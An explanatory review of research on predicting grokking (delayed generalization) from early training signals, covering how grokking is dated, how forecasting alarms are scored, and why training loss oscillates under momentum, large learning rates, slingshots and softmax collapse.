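# Predicting grokking from early training: loss oscillations and early-warning signals

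## What grokking is and what it means to predict it

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training data early, keeps failing on other examples for a long time, and then starts getting those right too, without any change to the training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. According to Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, the team, at OpenAI, had accidentally left a model training for much longer than usual. The verb comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it so deeply that one merges with it. In the most extreme run that Power and colleagues show, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do so on the remaining data.

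Grokking can take a million training steps to appear, so since 2023 several groups have looked for signals early in a run that show whether it will happen and roughly when.

### Addition modulo 97

Most of the evidence comes from a toy task in which a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and gives the remainder after division by 97. For example, 50 + 60 gives 13. There are only 9,409 (97 × 97) such sums, so a researcher can train a model on some of them and test it on all the rest.

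The network is usually a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It receives a sum as four symbols ("50", "+", "60", "=") and outputs a probability for each of the 97 possible answers. The symbols are arbitrary, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes right after 50, and the network must learn any structure from the equations it trains on. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because the network sees part of a table and has to fill in the blanks.

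A network can do well on the equations it was trained on by memorizing them or by finding a rule. Memorizing is easy for a model with about 400,000 weights and a few thousand training equations, but it doesn't help with the held-out equations. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks that had grokked addition modulo 113 and worked out the rule the networks had learned. They represent each number as a position on a circle and add by rotating around it.

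*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical run on addition modulo 97, with half of the equations used for training and the other half held out. Training accuracy reached 100% before step 300, but held-out accuracy did not reach 100% until about step 7,000.

They divide such a run by four training steps: when training accuracy first leaves zero, when it reaches 100%, and when held-out accuracy does each of these. Before the second step, the network is still learning its training set. Between the second and third, it has memorized the training set but has not begun to generalize, and between the third and fourth, it generalizes. Grokking is remarkable for the delay between the second and fourth steps. For simplicity, though, they count every run that generalizes as grokking, however short the delay, so strictly speaking they predict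 generalization.

Grokking can also be induced outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, mostly by shrinking the training set and starting the network with unusually large weights. The effect was generally weaker than on arithmetic. Modular addition is also convenient for studying forecasting because a complete run takes minutes or hours on one graphics card, so a researcher can do dozens of runs, including ones that fail.

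### The vocabulary of a training run

The *loss* is the number that training is meant to reduce. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples, so it approaches zero as those probabilities approach 1. Accuracy is the fraction of examples for which the network's top answer is correct, so the loss can keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%.

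In a *gradient step*, the training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of that move. Notsawo and colleagues use the whole training set for every step, so each step in their runs is also an epoch (one pass through the data).

*Weight decay* pulls all weights towards zero at each training step. The *weight norm* is the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. The *training fraction* is the share of all possible equations that goes into the training set.

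These settings have very different effects on the two moments that define grokking. In a toy experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which one small network learned to imitate another, the number of steps to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the number of steps to generalize was inversely proportional to it. Their explanation is that a network with large weights quickly finds a solution that fits the training data, but at a weight norm too high for good generalization. The network generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk the weights, which takes twice as long when weight decay is halved.

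The training fraction has a larger effect. Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, each percentage point they removed lengthened the median wait for generalization by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplied the wait more than fivefold. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell. The learning rate also mattered, and networks generalized within the step budget only when it was within a range of about a factor of ten.

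Researchers have not settled which conditions are necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularization, meaning weight decay or another pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues left weight decay out of their million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

### Why the flat stretch is a problem

Between step 300 and step 7,000, training and held-out accuracy hardly help predict grokking. Training accuracy is 100%, and held-out accuracy stays low for most of that time. Xu (2026) notes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a model with perfect training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy may be about to grok, or may never generalize. Notsawo and colleagues plot their successful run next to one that had still not generalized after 10,000 steps.

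Before a model groks, held-out loss changes a little more than held-out accuracy, but it gets worse. In Power and colleagues' modular-division run, it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. The usual rule of stopping training when held-out loss rises would have ended that run far too early, near step 100.

Even so, the network is changing throughout. Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished solution looked like, so they could measure how much of it was present at each step of training by deleting parts of the network's computation. When they kept only the few rotation frequencies that the final network used, the loss improved steadily well before held-out accuracy moved. They describe three overlapping stages: memorization, then the gradual formation of the rotation mechanism alongside the memorized answers, then a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorized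 part. Held-out accuracy jumps during the cleanup, when the general mechanism already exists.

This is the best reason to think grokking can be forecast, since there is something to detect during the plateau. But the measures can't be used to forecast it, because they depend on frequencies that we can identify only after the network has grokked, and only on a task that somebody has already reverse-engineered. A practical forecast needs a substitute that works without knowing the network's final solution.

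Predicting grokking early would mostly save computing time. Mapping which combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training fraction lead to grokking requires training each one to the end, and the combinations near the boundary are the slowest. Notsawo and colleagues trained every cell of such a grid for 10,000 steps, while their proposed signal uses only the first 400, or 4% of the run. Irina Rish, one of the team, told Communications of the ACM that one could drop runs without the signal and save the rest of their computation. This works only if the signal rarely misses a run that would have grokked, which a high correlation across a grid does not establish.

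### Whether and when

"Predicting grokking" can mean predicting whether a run will generalize at all or predicting at what step it will. The literature often conflates the two, but a method can predict one well and be useless for the other.

Notsawo and colleagues address whether a run will grok. They compute a single number from each run's early loss curve, but it doesn't predict when grokking will happen. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) instead predicts the time of grokking. It fits two constants on one setting (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1, modulus 97), then predicts the grokking time of 46 further runs across 14 other settings. All 46 runs grokked, so accurate predictions would show that the formula can estimate when a run will grok if it is already known to do so, but would leave open how to recognize a run that won't.

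In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) show that a measure can separate runs that grok from runs that don't, yet fail as an early warning. In a pool of 22 runs, ranking by weight norm placed a randomly chosen grokking run above a randomly chosen non-grokking run 98% of the time. But when they used the norm as an alarm, with a threshold chosen to allow the same rate of false alarms as their own signal, it never fired on the test runs. The peak value of their own signal was much worse than the norm at sorting whole runs, but the signal fired before grokking in three quarters of the grokking runs in the test set. The pool is small, and the runs differ in weight decay, which governs both the norm and whether a run groks, and so presumably explains much of the norm's success at sorting.

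A method that ranks runs correctly by grokking time may still give no warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports an example from small language models learning to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A threshold on the training loss ranked 30 runs by when this ability appeared as accurately as a signal from inside the network. The internal signal came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, but the loss crossed its threshold a median of only 50 steps before, when the change was already under way.

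Whether a run will grok is also tied more closely to when it will grok than it seems. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weight norm of their networks fixed throughout training and found that the time to grok grew exponentially with the value they chose. Above a certain norm the networks appeared never to grok, but only because the step budget was too short. Predicting whether a run will grok therefore always means predicting whether it will grok within a given number of steps, and a run forecast not to grok may still do so later.

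### What a forecaster may look at

Proposed signals differ in what they need to know, and this fixes the rival that each has to beat.

The prediction methods that need the least data use only the training loss, which every training program logs anyway. A simple threshold on the same curve is the obvious alternative. Wang and colleagues use slightly more data, the probabilities that the network gives to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. None of these methods uses held-out data, which makes them attractive when labelled test examples are scarce or when nobody knows yet what ability will appear late in training.

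Other signals need the weights. Xu's signal uses the current weights and fresh batches of training data, and it takes 20 forward and backward passes through the network at each measurement, repeated every few hundred steps. Anyone with the weights can also get the weight norm from one line of code and almost no computation, so a signal like Xu's is worth the extra passes only if it predicts grokking better than the norm does.

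Other signals use labelled held-out data. Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that the network's internal representations of held-out examples start to cluster by class during the plateau, before accuracy jumps. This is interesting as an account of the plateau, but to be useful as a forecast, the clustering must show the change appreciably sooner than held-out loss and accuracy, which anyone with the labels can plot directly.

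Weight decay, learning rate and training fraction are known before training starts, and they strongly affect whether and when a network groks. If a signal is tested on runs with many different settings, it may predict grokking only because it reflects those settings, in which case a lookup table would do as well. The fairest test compares runs that have the same settings and differ only in their random initialization. Some quantities can't be used for prediction because they can't be measured in advance. One version of the formula in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* needs a measurement that exists only once the run has grokked, so the paper reports it as a baseline.

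Researchers have proposed a few kinds of early signal. The oldest is oscillation in the early training loss, which Notsawo and colleagues measure by splitting the loss curve into its frequency components. They connect these oscillations to slingshots, which are repeated bursts of instability late in training. A second kind comes from the study of critical transitions, the abrupt changes of state seen in climate, physics and the brain. Rish told Communications of the ACM that the loss-oscillation work started from the intuition that some quantity tends to fluctuate strongly before a major transition such as an epileptic seizure. In theory, a system close to such a transition also recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Newer methods monitor the training dynamics directly. Wang and colleagues fit a linear model to short windows of training and give a warning when the model no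 longer fits well. Xu takes two gradient steps in one order and then in the other, and treats a growing difference between the results as a sign that the loss surface around the network has become strongly curved.

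## Defining the event, the comparison runs and the score

Before testing any of these signals, a researcher has to decide which step counts as the moment of grokking, which runs count as failures, and how to score an alarm. These choices can change a reported lead time by thousands of steps even when the signal stays the same.

### When a run has grokked

Held-out accuracy rises over many steps and can fall back afterwards, so the step at which a run counts as having grokked depends on the criterion. Notsawo and colleagues use the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 100%, and Wang and colleagues use the first crossing of 99%. Xu requires at least 98% at three checks in a row. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, check every 200 epochs and use the first check above 95%.

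The accuracy threshold used to date grokking matters because the last few percentage points can take a long time. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) normally dates grokking at 90% accuracy but repeats the analysis at 95% and 99%. Its results imply a median grokking time on modular addition of about 17,500 steps at 90% and 21,500 at 99%. An alarm that fired when accuracy reached 90% would have no lead under the 90% threshold and a lead fraction of almost a fifth under the 99% threshold.

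How long the network must stay at that level can matter far more. One of Xu's tasks uses the Dyck language, the set of strings of correctly matched parentheses. The network reads 24 parentheses and gives the number still open at each position. It trains on only 50 strings. At the highest learning rate, 0.01, held-out accuracy crossed 98% 80 to 87 times in each of three runs. One run first crossed it at step 900 but did not stay above it for three checks in a row until step 11,900.

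Xu's alarm, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, also fired at step 900 in that run. Its lead time is therefore 11,000 steps (92% of the grokking time) on the three-check criterion and zero on the first-crossing criterion. The three-check criterion makes sense if the goal is a network that works reliably. But the network had already reached 98% at step 900, so the alarm gave no warning before the ability first appeared.

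Networks can also lose their accuracy much later. Hampton and colleagues trained 50 two-layer networks on modular arithmetic for 50,000 epochs each. Half had a standard design, and half had changes meant to speed up grokking, such as rescaling internal activations to a fixed length. All 50 crossed 95% accuracy, but 22 of the 25 standard networks and 7 of the 25 modified ones were back at 95% or below at some later check. The modified networks crossed much earlier (after 1,608 epochs on average, against 18,368) and relapsed less often, but fewer of them were above 95% at the final check (20, against 23 standard networks). Hampton and colleagues analyzed the relapses only after seeing the final accuracies, and they recommend that future studies register in advance both a first-crossing outcome and a sustained or final one. Forecasting studies should do the same and report a lead time for each.

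The interval between checks limits the precision of a lead time. The modified one-layer networks in the same study crossed 95% after 768 epochs on average, so checking every 200 epochs leaves a typical crossing time uncertain by about a quarter.

The criterion should also be an absolute level. Howe at first defined the event as the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score, but one unusually high value late in training made this definition fail. Such a criterion also can't be used during training, because nobody knows a run's maximum until the run ends.

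Some runs generalize with hardly any delay. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, runs with a weight decay of 2 reached 99% by step 1,528 on average, compared with step 3,398 for runs with a weight decay of 1. Wang and colleagues leave the faster runs out of the score, while Notsawo and colleagues would count them as grokking. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of the plateau, but anyone monitoring new runs will encounter them and get alarms on some.

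### Runs that do not grok

Researchers can measure false alarms only on runs that do not grok. Howe divides such runs into three kinds, and an alarm means something different for each kind.

A *budget-censored* run would have grokked with more training. An alarm on such a run may well be correct, but it counts as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues stop every run at 6,000 steps, which is less than twice the average grokking time at a weight decay of 1. Their alarm fired on 6 of the 12 non-grokking runs in the test set, and some of those could have grokked with more steps.

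In a *structurally blocked* run, the network has learned the wrong structure and more steps won't help. Hampton and colleagues may have found an example. They trained 20 networks in two configurations with rescaled activations but no weight decay or normalization of the output weights, and none crossed 95% within 50,000 epochs. When they added weight decay to one of these configurations, all 10 networks crossed, after 4,500 epochs on average. But no one can prove from a finite run that a network is blocked. In Truong, Doan and colleagues' experiments with a fixed weight norm, described above, some runs appeared never to grok but only needed more steps.

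The third kind avoids this doubt because the researcher builds the run so that the ability can't form. On arithmetic, this usually means giving the training equations random answers, so that there is no rule to find. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) warns that labels which amount to a 113-entry lookup would defeat the purpose of the control. For example, if each possible sum modulo 113 got a random new label, a network could still learn to add and then look up the label.

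For language models, Howe blocked the ability to continue a repeated sequence either by training on text without repetition or by using a one-layer network, which cannot form the required mechanism. The alarm detects a component that attends to the previous word and forms before the ability does. It never fired on 10 runs without repetition. Howe then created a second language in which the previous word helps predict the next one for unrelated reasons, so the component forms even when the ability can't. In this language, the alarm fired on all 10 blocked runs. A stricter rule, which also requires the network to have started copying a little, gave no false alarms in either language.

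The false-alarm rate depends on how closely the comparison runs resemble runs that grok. Runs with random labels are an easy test for a signal that tracks progress towards a rule, because there is no rule to learn. Runs that make partial progress and then stall are a harder test, and researchers are likely to meet them in practice.

### How long to wait

To decide when to give up on a run, Notsawo and colleagues estimate how long generalization ought to take. They trained networks with settings known to produce grokking at various training fractions, and fitted the curve

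t4(r) = a r^(−γ) + b

where r is the training fraction, t4 is the grokking time, and a, γ and b are fitted constants. If a run with other settings has not generalized by step t4(r) + 1,000, they stop it and count it as non-grokking.

For modular addition they found γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10^15 and b = 1,443. These constants only give sensible values if r is in percent. The rule then gives a budget of about 2,500 steps when half of the equations are in the training set, 6,600 steps at 30%, and 98,000 steps at 20%. Because small training sets need much larger budgets, a study that gives every run the same budget will fill its non-grokking group with runs that had too little data to grok in time.

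The rule also seems too strict at large training fractions. Notsawo and colleagues' own example run with a 50% training fraction generalized near step 7,000, but the rule would have stopped it at about step 2,500. The curve probably comes from faster settings, since they note that smaller learning rates need more steps. They accept that a stopped run might still have generalized and that the formula breaks down for very small training sets.

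Even a budget tailored to the settings would miss some runs, because chance also affects the grokking time. When Truong trained transformers that differed only in their random initialization, some grokked after about 1,000 steps and others after more than 100,000. A safer approach is to continue a sample of the apparent failures for several times the normal budget and report how many grok.

If a run reaches its budget without grokking, we still know that its grokking time is longer than the budget. Hampton and colleagues therefore enter 50,000 epochs for every run that did not cross. Only 8 of their 25 standard one-layer networks crossed, after 37,350 epochs on average. Including the other 17 raises the average to 45,952, which still underestimates the true mean because those 17 would have taken longer than 50,000 epochs. Researchers also need to keep track of which runs hit the limit. An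 early draft of *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* stated that none of its runs had hit the limit, but 37 of 64 had.

### Scoring an alarm

A monitor computes its signal during the run and fires an *alarm* at the first step where the signal crosses a preset threshold. The *lead time* is the grokking time minus the alarm time, and the *lead fraction* is the lead time divided by the grokking time. Howe gives an alarm that fires after the event a score of zero. A run that groks without an alarm is a miss.

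The *detection rate* is the share of grokking runs on which the alarm fires before the event. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-grokking runs on which it fires. *Precision* is the share of alarms followed by grokking. It depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs that grok.

Some papers also report an *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98 but never triggered an alarm. Their own signal had an AUROC of about 0.93, but their chosen threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 50% on the same test runs.

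Lead time is the most quoted of these numbers and the easiest to inflate, because papers often average it only over successful alarms. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm fire earlier on every run, which increases the average lead time, and the extra false alarms don't enter the average. An alarm that fires at step 1 of every run has a detection rate of 100% and a lead fraction of nearly 100%, but it is useless because it can't distinguish runs that grok from runs that don't.

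Wang and colleagues' results show this trade-off. Their chosen rule requires the signal to exceed ten times its baseline in two successive windows of training. It detected 4 of 5 grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and fired on 6 of 12 non-grokking runs. A looser rule, which needs only one window at five times the baseline, detected all 5 with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but fired on 11 of the 12 non-grokking runs. The looser rule is better on lead time and detection rate, but only 5 of its 16 alarms were correct. That is a precision of 31%, when 29% of all the runs grokked, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether a run would grok.

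*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) used the first part of each run as a baseline window and set an alarm to fire when a signal rose three standard deviations above its mean in that window. One signal measured how far the first layer's weights had concentrated on a few frequencies. Its alarm fired before grokking on all 15 grokking runs of a simple feed-forward network, but it also fired on all 5 runs with random labels. The median lead was 10,000 steps with a baseline window of 2,500 steps, 7,500 with a window of 5,000, and 2,500 with a window of 10,000. The alarm nearly always fired at the first measurement after the window closed, so the lead shrank by exactly as much as the window grew.

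To prevent this, Howe chooses thresholds using only the training runs and allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Lead times are then comparable between signals because the same limit applies to each. A complete report would also give the detection rate, since missing the difficult runs can improve a rule's average lead time.

### Precision depends on how many runs grok

Suppose an alarm has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and a researcher tests it on 10 grokking and 30 non-grokking runs. It fires on 8 of the grokking runs and 6 of the non-grokking runs, so 8 of its 14 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.57.

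Now suppose that only 5% of runs grok. Of 1,000 runs, 50 grok and the alarm catches 40 of them. It also fires on 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of 230 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.17, though the alarm itself is no worse than before. In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate q,

precision = dq / (dq + f(1 − q)).

A base rate of 5% is realistic. In one task in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), only 24 of 508 runs (4.7%) met the paper's criteria for grokking. In another, 177 of 1,000 runs finished with a held-out accuracy of at least 95%, but only 105 met the full criteria, which also required accuracy to stay at the threshold for three more checks. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, an alarm with a precision of 0.46 under the looser definition would have a precision of 0.32 under the stricter one. On a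 third task every initialization grokked clearly, so an alarm for whether a run will grok would be pointless.

If 5% of runs grok, an alarm that detects 80% of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 4% to reach 50% precision. Most studies have too few non-grokking runs to show that an alarm is this reliable.

### What zero false alarms proves

If an alarm's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it stays silent on n independent non-grokking runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%, which gives

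p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an alarm doesn't fire on any of 5 non-grokking runs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 45%, because an alarm with that rate has a one in twenty chance of not firing on any of them. With 10 runs the bound is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm.

Howe requires at least five non-grokking runs in both the training and the test set, after a threshold fitted with a single such run turned out to be meaningless. Five runs are enough to reject a very bad alarm but too few to show that an alarm meets the 5% limit. Howe's stricter rule for language models raised no false alarms in 33 runs, which gives an upper bound of 8.7% on its false-alarm rate. That bound assumes the 33 runs are representative of later runs, but they came from artificial languages and networks that Howe designed to fail.

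Trying many rules makes the problem worse. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold on the feed-forward network. Only one, which used gradient size with a window of 5,000 steps, was early on all 15 grokking runs and did not fire on any of the 5 random-label runs. An alarm that fires on half of all non-grokking runs has a 1 in 32 chance of not firing on any of five such runs, so about two of 63 such alarms would pass that test by luck. The combinations here are not independent, and they also had to be early on every grokking run, but the paper is right to call the result exploratory. With a window of 2,500 steps, the same signal fired on all 5 random-label runs.

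Small samples also make detection rates uncertain. Wang and colleagues' result of 4 out of 5 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to over 99%.

### The moment of measurement

Researchers often describe what a network has learned by measuring it at the grokking step. Truong found that these measurements often don't represent the finished network.

The measurement was the *effective rank* of the network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into a vector. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the table uses. Truong trained feed-forward networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, well beyond grokking, while holding the weight norm at various fixed values. In every group of runs that fully generalized, the effective rank kept falling after held-out accuracy had risen. At the grokking step it was typically three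 to five times its final value. In the fastest groups it fell from about 50 to about 7. In transformers, the effective rank at the grokking step was closer to its final value, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times.

A measurement at the grokking step can also hide differences between networks. Two groups of runs with nearly the same weight norm had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking. After long training, the first group's rank was 42 and the second's was 12. The first group never fully generalized, with accuracy levelling off near 99%, but a 90% criterion still counted it as grokked.

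After grokking, effective rank took a median of 17,000 to 18,000 more steps to settle near its final value, about as long as the network had taken to grok. Truong also found that adding layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations, postponed most of the fall in effective rank until after grokking. This result comes from only a few runs, and a follow-up experiment ruled out the most natural explanation for it.

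Effective rank is therefore a poor alarm for grokking, at least in these networks. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* supports this, since its alarms based on effective rank and two related measures fired a median of 8,000 to 23,500 steps after grokking and were early on at most 2 of 15 runs. Effective rank's value at the grokking step is also a poor target for an early signal, because the network is still changing at that point.

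Training for longer does not entirely solve this. In some of Truong's runs with low weight decay, the effective rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later as the weight norm doubled. Truong's procedure therefore checks that the final value has stopped changing, marks runs that ended too early to tell, and excludes groups that did not fully generalize. Truong doesn't claim that any particular published study reached a wrong conclusion by measuring too early.

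A sustained criterion also makes it easy to record the event too late, because the researcher can confirm that it has been met only at the last check. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, the code was meant to save the weights at the first epoch that met the criterion, but it saved them only after the criterion had held for the required time. In a forecasting study, the same mistake would add the waiting period to every lead time.

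## Why the training loss oscillates

A loss curve can oscillate for several reasons, some of them unrelated to whether the network is learning a rule. The oldest proposed signal uses only the first 400 training steps, so it can't capture oscillations that start thousands of steps after memorization.

### Momentum

Most optimizers use *momentum*, meaning each update includes a fraction b of the previous one. Notsawo and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, and set b to 0.9.

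Momentum alone can make the loss oscillate. Take a model with a single weight x and the loss ½Lx², where L is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss bends upwards. The gradient is Lx, so with learning rate h the weight moves according to

x(t+1) = (1 + b − hL) x(t) − b x(t−1).

Substituting x(t) = r^t gives r² − (1 + b − hL) r + b = 0. The roots of this equation are complex when

(1 + b − hL)² < 4b.

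In that case the weight repeatedly overshoots the minimum and swings back, and the swings shrink by a factor of √b at each step. *Iterative approaches to the self-consistent nuclear energy density functional problem* (2018) shows that this kind of update is equivalent to simulating a damped spring in small time steps. When the condition holds, the spring has too little friction to settle without swinging.

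The swing advances by an angle θ each step, where cos θ = (1 + b − hL) / (2√b), so a full swing takes 2π/θ steps. With b = 0.9 and hL = 0.01, (1 + b − hL)² is 3.572, which is less than 4b = 3.6, so the weight swings, with a period of about 71 steps. The loss depends on x², so it rises on both sides of the minimum and peaks twice per swing, or about every 36 steps. If the weight starts at rest, the loss reaches zero near step 23 and climbs back to about 2% of its starting value near step 35.

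The model has one weight and no data, so these oscillations involve no learning. The condition for them is also easy to meet, since with b = 0.9 it holds for every hL from 0.0026 to 3.8. The oscillations get faster as the curvature rises, and at hL = 0.1 the period is about 20 steps. A network has many directions with different curvatures, so it can oscillate at many periods at once.

But this ringing dies out quickly. Once the condition holds, the loss from that direction shrinks by about 10% per step whatever the curvature, and each peak in the example is about 40 times lower than the one before. For ringing to last 400 steps, something must keep disturbing the weights. Random batches would do this, but Notsawo and colleagues use the full training set at every step. The remaining possible causes are changes in the loss surface as the weights move and changes in Adam's step sizes.

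The numbers also apply to Adam with two adjustments. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − b before adding it to the momentum, so hL = 0.01 in the example corresponds to hL = 0.1 in Adam's convention. Adam also divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the effective learning rate changes throughout training.

### Learning rates that are too large

Gradient descent without momentum multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − hL at each step, where h is the learning rate and L is the curvature. If hL is above 2, this factor is below −1, so every step lands on the other side of the minimum and further away. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20, where a learning rate of 0.09 (hL = 1.8) converges and one of 0.11 (hL = 2.2) diverges.

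Momentum raises the limit on hL to 2 + 2b, or 3.8 when b = 0.9. For the convention that Adam uses, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a limit of 2(1 + b)/(1 − b), or 38 when b = 0.9. According to *The Road Taken* (2026), the oscillation at this limit has a period of two steps for the standard forms of momentum. That is far faster than the slow ringing in the example, so measuring the loss spectrum could distinguish the two.

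On a true quadratic, exceeding the limit is fatal. Neural networks often survive it, because their curvature changes as the weights move.

One way they survive is the *catapult effect*, which Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out for a network with one hidden layer of width n and no nonlinearity. With a single training example whose correct output is 0, the output f and the curvature λ change exactly as follows:

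f(t+1) = (1 − hλ + h²f²/n) f

λ(t+1) = λ + (hf²/n)(hλ − 4)

Suppose hλ starts between 2 and 4. At first f²/n is tiny, so the curvature barely changes, and the error flips sign and grows at every step. Once f² is comparable to n, the curvature falls under the second equation. When hλ drops below 2, the error starts to shrink. With n = 1,000, h = 1.5, λ = 2 and f = 1, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps and is back below 0.5 by step 11, while the curvature falls from 2 to less than 0.15.

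If hλ starts below 2, the loss simply falls, and if it starts above 4, the loss diverges. For networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the upper limit was about 12 instead of 4. Between these limits, they expect the loss to rise and then fall within roughly the first 100 steps. This happens only once, whereas a ringing loss has a series of peaks.

Their theory and experiments use squared error, whereas grokking experiments on arithmetic mostly use cross-entropy. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds a catapult effect with losses closer to cross-entropy, depending on how separable the classes in the training data are, but it covers only linear networks.

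The second way training can continue at a large learning rate is the *edge of stability*. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/h, where h is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights began to oscillate when the sharpness passed 200, and about 215 steps later the oscillation was large enough to cause a visible spike in the loss. After that, the loss went up and down over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. When they cut the learning rate in a similar run, the sharpness immediately started rising again towards the new, higher value of 2/h.

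With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training as the network becomes confident in its answers, so these oscillations should fade after memorization. Liu, Cao and colleagues prove that the sharpness goes to zero as the network's predicted probabilities approach certainty.

### The slingshot

Slingshots occur much later in training than catapults. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but held-out accuracy started to improve only after 100,000 steps.

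In between, the network repeated a cycle. The weight norm of the last layer grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low and the *features*, the activations that the last layer receives, hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the features changed quickly. The norm levelled off until the next cycle began. Held-out accuracy typically jumped when the norm stopped growing.

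The cycle appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient size, but not with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. On modular division, stochastic gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor grokking at any of three learning rates, even after 1.5 million steps, three times as many as in the Adam runs.

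Adam adds a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradients are much smaller than ε, the update is roughly the gradient times h/ε. With the usual values of h = 0.001 and ε = 10^−8, this acts like a learning rate of 100,000, so updates can overshoot even when the loss surface is only very slightly curved. Thilak and colleagues suspected that this caused the spikes and tested the idea by varying ε. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. With ε = 10^−5 there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

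They concluded from this and similar experiments that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots and is absent without them. The correlation is real, but changing ε affects more than the slingshots. A large ε also makes updates tiny once the gradients are small, which could stop the network from learning a general rule even if spikes aren't needed for it. Thilak and colleagues also showed that weight decay produced comparable generalization much sooner, without a clear slingshot, and admitted they had no satisfactory theory of the cycle.

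Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers grokked with weight decay and never had a slingshot. This is compatible with Thilak and colleagues' claim, which is only about training without regularization. But a monitor that relies on slingshots would miss those runs. Nanda and colleagues also caused slingshots in a one-layer model by computing the loss with lower numerical precision.

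### Rounding errors in the loss

To compute the loss, a program converts the network's output scores into probabilities using the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In the standard 32-bit number format (float32), adding anything smaller than about 10^−7 to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the correct answer's score is about 16 or more above the others, the other scores no longer affect the sum, and the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1.

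Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this *softmax collapse*. The loss on such an example becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct answer's score. In their networks without weight decay, generalization stopped when softmax collapse began. Collapse began earlier with lower-precision numbers and smaller training sets, and with a small enough training set it began before held-out accuracy had improved at all.

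Networks reach softmax collapse because, once they classify every training example correctly, they can keep reducing the loss by scaling up their scores without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, and networks then grokked without regularization in settings where they otherwise didn't. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm either. Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse causes slingshots.

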